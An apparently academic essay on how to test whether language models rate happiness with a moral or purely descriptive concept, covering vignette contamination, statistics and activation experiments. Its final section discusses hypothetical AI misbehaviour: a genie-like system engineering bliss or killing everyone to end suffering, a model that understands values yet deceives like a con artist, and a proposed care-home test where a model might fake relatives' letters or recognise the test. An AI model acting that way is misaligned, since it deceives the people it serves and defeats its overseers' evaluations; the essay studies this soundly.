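The best remedy is to write new stories with the same structure. For example, Daniel repairs boilers for elderly customers, feels cheerful nearly every day, is seldom sad and likes the way his life has turned out. In one version he feels this way because he leaves people's homes warm and safe, and in the other because he breaks working parts and charges people to replace them. As in Sarah's story, his good feelings come from what he does to others. But neither version suggests alcoholism or a disturbed mind, and Kneer and Haybron attribute much of the original effect to such suggestions.

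The new crime is also much milder than murder. If the moral effect is smaller for Daniel than for Sarah, the model may have recalled the published result for Sarah, or fraud may lower its happiness ratings less than murder does. Human ratings of both characters would help separate these explanations. If the effect shrinks as much in people as in the model, there is no need to assume that the model recalled the published result.

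New wording can't remove what a model has learned about the finding. A model trained on text about the nurse may still identify the boiler story as the same kind of experiment. Once the researcher publishes the new stories, they can also end up in the next model's training text.

#### Changing names and crimes

An easier remedy is to keep Sarah's story but change her name, her job and the poison. This guards against little more than memorisation of the exact text and its rating, because the sentences about her feelings would still be recognisable. Schröder and colleagues also found that several models gave much the same ratings to a familiar scenario after small changes of wording had reversed its meaning. A lightly edited story may therefore get the original's rating.

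A more systematic version combines parts, so that ten jobs with five pairs of deeds for each give 50 pairs of stories. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes drawing stories at random from such a set, choosing the prompt with one half of the sample, and measuring the model's agreement with people on the other half. The estimate is valid for the full set of 50 pairs even if the model has memorised some of them, but it doesn't apply to other stories or show why the model agrees or disagrees with people.

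#### Testing what the model remembers

The researcher can also test directly whether the model has memorized the study. One way is to give it the first half of Sarah's story and check whether it continues with the original sentences. Another is to describe the experiment and ask what the participants did. The researcher should run these tests in separate conversations from the ratings, so that they don't prompt the model to recall the study when it rates Sarah.

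Asking a chatbot to recite a text is more informative when it succeeds than when it fails. It may fail because its developer trained it not to reproduce published work, or because it learned the finding but not the wording. Even a model that can state the finding may not use it, as the tests in *HumanStudy-Bench* showed for other classic studies.

To be certain whether a model has seen a vignette before, the researcher needs a model whose training text is public and can be searched for the story of Sarah and the gummy bears. Developers of the largest commercial models rarely release this text. They usually publish only the date at which it ends, but the researcher can still use that date to make sure that a new story was written later.

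### The same gap with a different spread

The table compares people's ratings in the first study of *True Happiness* with those of two invented models.

| | Good version | Bad version | Gap | Standard deviations | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.34 | 5.44 | 0.90 | 1.09 and 1.62 | 0.65 |
| Model A | 6.34 | 5.44 | 0.90 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 3.00 |
| Model B | 6.34 | 6.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.67 |

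The raw gap in scale points correctly shows that Model A matches people and Model B does not, but d suggests the opposite. Model A has exactly the human averages, but its d is 3 (0.90 divided by 0.30), more than four times the human value, so d alone would suggest that it greatly exaggerates the moral effect. Model B has almost the same d as people, although its gap is less than a quarter of theirs.

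Raw gaps can also mislead, because very different sets of answers can have the same average. Suppose half of the people rate the poisoner 4 and the other half rate her 7, while a model answers 5 half the time and 6 the other half. Both average 5.5, although the people are divided over whether she is happy and the model mildly agrees every time. People probably disagreed strongly about the celebrity-chasing Maria, whose ratings averaged 3.5 with a standard deviation of 2.46, which is large for a seven-point scale.

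The earth mover's distance measures this kind of mismatch. It is the smallest average number of scale points that the ratings in one set have to move to match the other set. In the example, the 4s move up to 5 and the 7s move down to 6, so the distance is 1 point even though the averages are equal. For the within-subjects version, the researcher should also report how often the model gives both Sarahs the same rating, because about two thirds of the human participants did.

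### A thousand answers from one model

A thousand answers from one model resemble a thousand answers from a single participant who has no memory of the previous ones. Himmelreich lists this lack of independence among the limitations of his study.

Standard significance tests on repeated ratings don't show how the model would respond to another story or another wording. If Model A rates each Sarah 100 times, the standard error of the gap between the two average ratings is 0.30 × √(2/100), or about 0.04 points, and the gap is more than 20 times as large. With 1,000 ratings of each Sarah, even a gap of 0.03 points would be statistically significant.

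The researcher should treat the pair of stories as the unit of analysis. Suppose a model rates twelve pairs, each with several wordings, and the average gap is 0.90 points. If the gaps for the individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.80, the standard error is 0.80/√12, or 0.23, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.4 points. Collecting another thousand answers per story would hardly change this interval, but adding twelve more pairs would narrow it to roughly 0.6 to 1.2 if their gaps varied as much.

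Testing more models doesn't replace testing more vignettes. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so agreement among five models is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent sources.

Repeated answers are still useful for estimating a model's average when its probabilities aren't available. With a standard deviation of 0.30, 20 answers are enough to estimate the average for one prompt to within about 0.13 points. Twelve pairs of stories in four wordings make 96 prompts, so a complete between-subjects run would need 1,920 answers from each model in each reasoning mode.

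## What a model's answers show about the conception of happiness it learned

Suppose a model rates the poisoner 0.9 points less happy than the kind nurse, as people did. The model may have an evaluative concept of happiness, or it may have a descriptive one and assume that anyone who poisons children is secretly tormented. It may also be repeating what people have written about happiness. These ratings fit all three explanations, so a researcher needs other stories to determine which is right.

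### Predictions for four possibilities

In every story this table covers, the character feels good and is satisfied with life. The first three columns compare the character's happiness with that of a decent or undeceived person who feels the same. The last column compares how unhappy the poisoner and the kind nurse are. An asterisk marks an inference rather than a prediction that the human studies make or test.

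| What the model has learned | Extreme wrongdoing (poisoning children) | Socially sanctioned wrongdoing (owning slaves) | Deception (loved ones only pretend) | "Is she unhappy?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A descriptive concept | Equally happy | Equally happy | Equally happy | No difference* |
| A descriptive concept, plus the belief that wicked people suffer inwardly | Less happy, unless the story says she is at peace | Equally happy, or nearly | Equally happy* | The poisoner is more unhappy* |
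| An evaluative concept | Less happy, even if she is at peace | Less happy, unless only pleasure in the wrongdoing counts* | Equally happy if only morality counts, less happy if contact with reality counts* | No difference |
| What people have written about happiness, which it repeats | Less happy in familiar stories, unpredictable in new ones* | Depends on which texts it follows* | Depends on which texts it follows* | Depends on which texts it follows* |

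A low happiness rating for the poisoner rules out only a descriptive concept without a belief that she suffers. The unhappiness rating in the last column is more useful. If "unhappy" refers only to a state of mind, as Phillips and colleagues concluded in 2011, a model with an evaluative concept of happiness should rate the poisoner as less happy but not as more unhappy. If the low happiness rating instead comes from a belief that she suffers, the model should also rate her as more unhappy. The human experiments on this question used characters who already felt bad, so the researcher would need new human ratings for a cheerful poisoner.

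The deception column can show whether a model's concept of happiness requires contact with reality, but not whether the concept is moral or descriptive, because the deceived man has done nothing wrong. People seem to give such external facts little weight. *Happiness and well-being* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) tested several expressions, including "happy", "doing well" and "good life", and found that all of them were far more sensitive to a person's psychological states than to external conditions.

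A model that repeats what it has read could imitate any of the other rows. If it reproduced the published results on both Sarah (the poisoner) and the slaveholder, it would rate Sarah as clearly less happy and the slaveholder as only slightly less happy. A model that had learned to treat wicked people as suffering inwardly would give the same ratings. The researcher can detect repetition only with stories that nobody has written about, where the ratings of a model that repeats its reading should become erratic.

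No single row fits all of people's answers. Morality affected their happiness ratings less when the wrongdoing was socially sanctioned, as the belief in inward suffering predicts. But morality had no detectable effect on their unhappiness ratings, which fits the evaluative concept better. So even if a model matched people in every column, we couldn't tell from that which concept either of them has.

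### Four premises

An argument from a model's answers to its concept of happiness, and from there to its behavior, needs these premises:

1. The model's answers apply the word "happy". They don't come from recalling a study or from trained caution.
2. The pattern in human answers reveals the human concept.
3. If a model's answers match the human ones, its concept matches too.
4. The concept that a system shows in its answers also guides what it does.

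A researcher who only wants to describe how a model uses the word needs premise 1. Claiming that the model has learned the human concept also requires premises 2 and 3. Premise 4 matters for predicting what an AI system would do if told to make people happy.

### Premise 1: the answers apply the word

A low rating for the poisoner can come from contamination, from fine-tuning that discourages kind words about murderers, or from both. Lin treats these as separate threats to psychological research on models, and the usual remedies each address only one. Giving a chatbot a new story removes most of the contamination but leaves the effect of fine-tuning, while giving a base model Sarah's story does the reverse. Giving a base model a new story addresses both threats, but base models may be too poor at using rating scales for the result to mean much.

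But trained caution can be tested as an explanation. A model that avoids saying anything favourable about a murderer should also give low ratings to "Sarah is energetic" and "Sarah is good at remembering names". If it rates the two Sarahs alike on those statements but differently on happiness, general caution is a poor explanation. Another test is whether the model rates the white supremacist Maria as less happy than the Maria who chases celebrities, as caution should make it do, or as happier, as people did.

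Recall is harder to exclude because a model can use what it has read without repeating it word for word. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) distinguish language models from Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that converses by looking up every reply in a table. Language models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But they take seriously the subtler worry that models interpolate, which means they do well on cases similar to their training examples and fail on cases far from them.

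The case of Daniel, the boiler repairman who cheats his customers, may be too similar to familiar stories about swindlers to answer this worry. A less familiar case might be a mapmaker who loves his work and secretly redraws a border so that a village loses its well. If the model responds to his wrongdoing much as it responds to Sarah's, that is better evidence that it is applying a general concept.

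The most direct test would control the model's training text. Millière and Buckner describe language models that learned grammar only from sentences whose subject and verb were next to each other. The models still chose the right verb when many words separated it from the subject, so they hadn't just memorised pairs of neighbouring words. For happiness, a researcher could train a small model on text without any passage about whether wicked people are happy, then ask it about Sarah. If it still rated the poisoner as less happy, the rating must have come from how writers use words like "happy" and "wicked" elsewhere. Removing every relevant passage would be difficult, and a small model might not understand the story.

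Premise 1 is thus the easiest to test. It could turn out true of one model and false of another.

### Premise 2: human answers reveal the human concept

If researchers can't agree on why people rate the poisoner as less happy, they will have the same disagreement about a model that reproduces those ratings. For example, if people were using the happiness scale to express disapproval, the model may have learned when to express disapproval, and its agreement with people would be weak evidence about the meaning of "happy".

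Even sincere answers may reflect a belief about happiness rather than the meaning of the word. Kneer and Haybron point out that when Aristotle identified happiness with a life of virtuous activity, he seems to have made a substantive claim about what is good for us, not just given a definition. Two people can both know what "healthy" means even if one of them thinks that nobody who eats meat can be healthy. They share a concept of health but have different conceptions of it. Happiness ratings can't distinguish concept from conception, so it is safer to say that a model has learned an evaluative conception of happiness than that morality is part of its concept.

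Premise 2 can still be true of some answers even if it isn't true of all. When people accept that a wrongdoer is at peace, rate him normally on other scales and still call him less happy, bias or doubts about his feelings are unlikely to explain their answer. A match between a model's answers and theirs is therefore more informative than a match with the overall average.

Discovering the ordinary concept of happiness wouldn't settle what happiness is or whether psychologists should use that concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on happiness separates the question of what the word means from the question of what happiness is. Haybron (2003) argues in *What do we want from a theory of happiness?* that analysing the concept isn't enough to answer the second question, and that a good theory should respect people's practical interests in happiness. Phillips and colleagues think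 the ordinary concept is evaluative, but they don't want psychologists to adopt it. They compare happiness with "preference" in economics, a technical term that economists shouldn't redefine just because the public uses the word differently.

#### Whether a model's intuitions could be better evidence

*Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* argues for studying models instead of people because people misunderstand philosophical scenarios and react to irrelevant details, and future models might do neither. The paper defends what it calls "non-predictive" research, in which researchers don't expect a model's answers to match human ones, and the model's answers may be better evidence where the two differ.

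The paper tests the idea on free will and determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including our choices. The models understood the scenarios better than human participants, especially the deterministic ones. But their answers still depended heavily on how the questions were framed and ordered. The paper concludes that models would need substantial technical improvements before their intuitions could replace human ones.

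Many human participants failed the check on the characters' feelings in the happiness vignettes, so better comprehension would be an advantage here. If a model's answers were reliably consistent with the feelings described in the story, they would at least be about the case the researchers wrote.

Even a model that understood every story perfectly would not be a better guide than English speakers to what "happy" means. The word's meaning depends on how they use it, so they can't all be wrong about it in the same way, though a careful reader can correct them about whether a scenario is deterministic. If the model used "happy" differently, it would be using the word in another sense.

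The proposal is more promising for the question of what happiness is, which popular opinion doesn't settle. But the model's answers come largely from human writing. If the model read the story more carefully, it could avoid misunderstandings, but not a bias that most writers share, such as a reluctance to grant wicked people anything good.

#### Which people a model resembles

The phrase "the human pattern" in Premise 2 also implies that there is only one. *Which Humans?* (2023) compared models' answers on psychological measures with large cross-cultural datasets. On cognitive tasks, the models most resembled people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and the resemblance fell steeply with cultural distance from those populations (r = −0.70). Those models are now several generations old, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

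Most of the human ratings of Sarah and the slaveholder come from similar populations, often Americans recruited online. A model that agrees with them may therefore agree with the people it resembles most. That agreement would be good evidence about a conception of happiness common among Americans, but weak evidence about a universal one.

The gap between the nice and the mean character was 0.94 points on a four-point scale among adults in China, and 1.49 points among adults in the researchers' first experiment. These were separate experiments, so the difference may not be cultural. Still, a model with a gap of 1.5 points in both English and Mandarin would match only the second group. Researchers should therefore use *kuai le* and *gao xing* in Mandarin prompts and compare the answers with those of Mandarin speakers. If a model's answers are the same in both languages when people's are not,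 it may be carrying English usage over into Chinese.

### Premise 3: matching answers imply a matching concept

Even a close match between a model's answers and people's on one question doesn't establish that the answers have the same basis. Two readers may both rate the poisoner 5, one because they think she must be tormented and the other because they think she is wicked. Wu and Dreher's study of whistleblowing found models that ranked a person's moral character as people did but attributed different motives to that person.

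Millière and Buckner describe this problem as the gap between performance and competence. Good answers are evidence that a model understands something, but the model can be right for the wrong reasons. It may also have a capacity but fail a test of it because of some unrelated difficulty. For example, a base model that can't use a seven-point scale may still have learned when people withhold the word "happy".

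#### Misleading words

Research on grammar suggests a way to find out what a model responds to. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should predict "are", but one that matches the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", will predict "is". Many language models pass such tests.

A happiness story could contain a similar trap. In this version, a kind Sarah works on a ward for children whom someone else poisoned with pesticide. Several died before she arrived, and she helps the others recover. The story contains the same grim words as the original, but she has done nothing wrong. A model that rates her happiness as low as the poisoner's is probably reacting to the words, while one that rates it close to the original kind nurse's has kept track of who did what. People should also rate the new story, because they may doubt that anyone could feel cheerful on such a ward.

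#### Changing the model's activations

Researchers can also examine how the model arrives at its rating. Finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it, so Millière and Buckner favour experiments that change the activations. In one, researchers erased the information about whether nouns were singular or plural, and the model got worse at choosing the verb form. This is strong evidence that it had been using that information.

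A comparable experiment on happiness would use many pairs of stories, each contrasting someone inwardly tormented with someone at peace, and none involving wrongdoing. The researcher would find the pattern of activations that distinguishes the tormented people, erase it while the model processes the story about Sarah, and ask for the happiness rating again. If the poisoner's rating rises to that of the kind nurse, the model had rated her lower because it represented her as suffering. If the gap closes only when the researcher erases information about right and wrong, an evaluative conception of happiness becomes more likely.

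The erasure could also damage the model in other ways, as the patching experiments on the Knobe effect may have done. Researchers should therefore check that the edited model still rates people with ordinary troubles, such as a long illness, as less happy than cheerful people. But if the model represents all suffering in the same way, it could fail this check without any other damage, because erasing inner torment would also erase the suffering caused by illness.

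#### What having a concept requires

Millière and Buckner reject the more general objection that a language model can't have concepts because it only predicts the next word. They call this the redescription fallacy because it mistakes the task that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. The objection also leaves out the later training that gives chatbots other objectives. Millière and Buckner are right that the objection fails as it stands, but its failure doesn't show that any model has the concept of happiness.

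Lin requires stronger evidence for stronger claims. To claim that a model gives the poisoner lower ratings, researchers need reliable answers and a sound experiment. To claim that it simulates people, they need its answers to match human answers even when the wording and format change. To claim that it shares people's mental processes, they need evidence about those processes, which matching answers can't provide. Lin also cites a strict theory of measurement under which a test is valid only if the thing it measures exists in the system and causes the scores. Erasing activations would come closer to meeting that standard than collecting more ratings would.

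One of Lin's concerns applies less strongly here. When a model agrees with "I worry about the future", calling it anxious is odd, because human anxiety involves a lasting self and a body that things can happen to. In the happiness vignettes, the model judges whether Sarah is happy and makes no claim about itself. People can judge whether someone is in love without being in love themselves, and a model might apply "happy" correctly without being happy. Anyone who thinks that a concept of happiness requires having felt happy will reject premise 3 whatever the experiments find.

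A model may also have learned more than one conception. Some writers may take morality into account when judging happiness while others ignore it, and a base model learns from both. It might continue a sermon with the claim that the wicked are never happy, but complete a psychology questionnaire by rating the contented poisoner's happiness a 7. A researcher could test for this by putting the same story and rating scale into several kinds of document. If the rating changes with the kind of document, the model has learned several ways of using the word "happy" and when writers use each one.

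### Premise 4: the concept guides what a system does

#### Engineered bliss

An old worry about powerful AI is that a machine told to make people happy would do so in a way that nobody wants. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) develop this worry by imagining an enormously powerful genie that follows the exact wording of its instructions without any common sense. The genie will return in fifty years, ask you for a consistent set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe forever. Muehlhauser and Helm think that a sufficiently powerful AI could resemble this genie.

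They then consider a machine instructed to maximise pleasure. Some neuroscientists hold that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. If the machine defined human pleasure this way, it could use drugs or surgery to add as much gloss as possible to everything people feel, which would be much like plugging everyone into Nozick's experience machine. Or it could alter our brains so that one easily arranged experience, such as lying still on the ground, felt as good as possible. If the definition also covered the reward signals of digital minds, the machine might fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its signal at the maximum.

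Other simple goals have similar problems. A machine that minimised human suffering might painlessly kill everyone, and one that maximised desire satisfaction might rewire people to want only what is easy to provide. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that human values are complex and hard to specify, and that pleasure is not the only thing we value. They recommend basing a machine's goals on what people would want under ideal conditions.

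Their argument is about values, and it doesn't show that people who lie on the ground in bliss aren't happy. On the descriptive conception, they are about as happy as anyone can be. Most people may use the word this way too, since they judge happiness mainly by what is going on in a person's mind. Teaching a machine to use "happy" exactly as people do would therefore not remove the danger. People may object to such a future because they would lose things other than happiness, such as real relationships and control over their own lives.

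#### Knowing what people value

Language models seem to weaken the worry, because they rarely interpret requests as the genie does. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that GPT-4 usually did what its users meant rather than what they literally said, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He contrasts this with an example that the MIRI researcher Nate Soares took from *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such tasks.

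Barnett's claim is that GPT-4 would tell anyone who asked which outcomes are good and which are bad, and he thought its judgments were approaching those of an average person. This is more specific than claiming that GPT-4 understands human values, since a system could understand them and lie about them or say nothing. Developers could use a later model's judgments as the objective for another system. He thinks MIRI had expected this part of the problem to be hard, so its researchers should have become more optimistic. He says he isn't claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values.

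Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, replied in the comments that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his view, the hard part is making it prefer those things. A con artist may understand perfectly what would make his victim happy and use that knowledge to rob her. Yudkowsky added that complexity still matters, because a complicated set of values is harder and riskier to get into a system's preferences than a simple one.

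Another commenter compared asking GPT-4 what is good with phoning a random stranger. The stranger can also tell good outcomes from bad ones, but nobody thinks that being able to call one solves the problem of controlling a superintelligence. Others replied that the stranger would be slow and wouldn't know the situation, while a language model inside the system could follow the system's reasoning at every step. The reply is fair, but it holds only if the system acts on the model's advice.

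Some commenters also questioned the sharp distinction between predicting human preferences and sharing them. One asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 only predicts them. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its training worked and generalised well. A commenter closer to MIRI's position accepted that current models care about our preferences in some sense, but asked whether a much more powerful system would still do so in new situations and under strong pressure to achieve a goal. This seems the best way to frame the disagreement, because experiments can at least partly investigate future behavior, and the question doesn't depend on what "caring" means.

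#### What each result would add

If a model had a descriptive concept of happiness, Barnett could point out that it had learned how most people use the word. But engineered bliss would then count as a complete success at making people happy, and the model would need to draw on its knowledge of other values to see what was wrong with engineered bliss. Five chatbots refused to enter the experience machine, which suggests that models have this knowledge.

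A **belief that wicked people suffer inwardly** would support Barnett a little more, because it would show that the model had also picked up a common theory about people's minds. The belief wouldn't rule out engineered bliss, since a machine could produce peace of mind as well as pleasure. A system with this belief might also try to make a murderer happier by removing his guilt.

An **evaluative concept** of happiness would exclude the contented poisoner but not users of the experience machine, who needn't have done anything wrong. Only a concept that requires contact with reality would exclude them. Kneer and Haybron also ask what comparisons of happiness would mean if the concept combined morality with good feelings. One person could be happier than another because she feels better, because she is a better person, or both. A system told to increase happiness could then try to improve people's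 characters, whether or not they asked.

If the model only repeats what people have written, its answers would undermine Barnett's argument. It could rate the experience machine as bad because philosophers have criticised it for fifty years, yet fail to identify an equally bad outcome that nobody has described. A powerful system would be likely to find such outcomes, just as the genie causes trouble by doing things its owner never thought of.

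None of these results would answer Yudkowsky, because happiness ratings only measure what a model knows. Lin lists a similar problem in personality research, where a model may agree with statements that describe a conscientious person but not work conscientiously. To test premise 4, a researcher has to compare what a model says with what it does.

For example, a model could run a simulated care home with the instruction to make the residents happier. It can spend its budget on family visits or write cheap fake letters from relatives who have stopped calling. In separate conversations, the model rates the happiness of residents who get real visits and of residents who believe the letters. If it rates them equally happy but still pays for the visits, something besides its concept of happiness is also guiding it, possibly its training in honesty. If it rates the deceived residents as less happy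 but writes the letters anyway, premise 4 fails for that model in that setting.

Even if the model chose the visits in a simulation, this would be limited evidence about how a more capable system with real power would act. The model might recognise the test, or it might behave well only while the visits are affordable. The researcher can check the second possibility by gradually raising the price of a visit and recording when the model starts to write letters.
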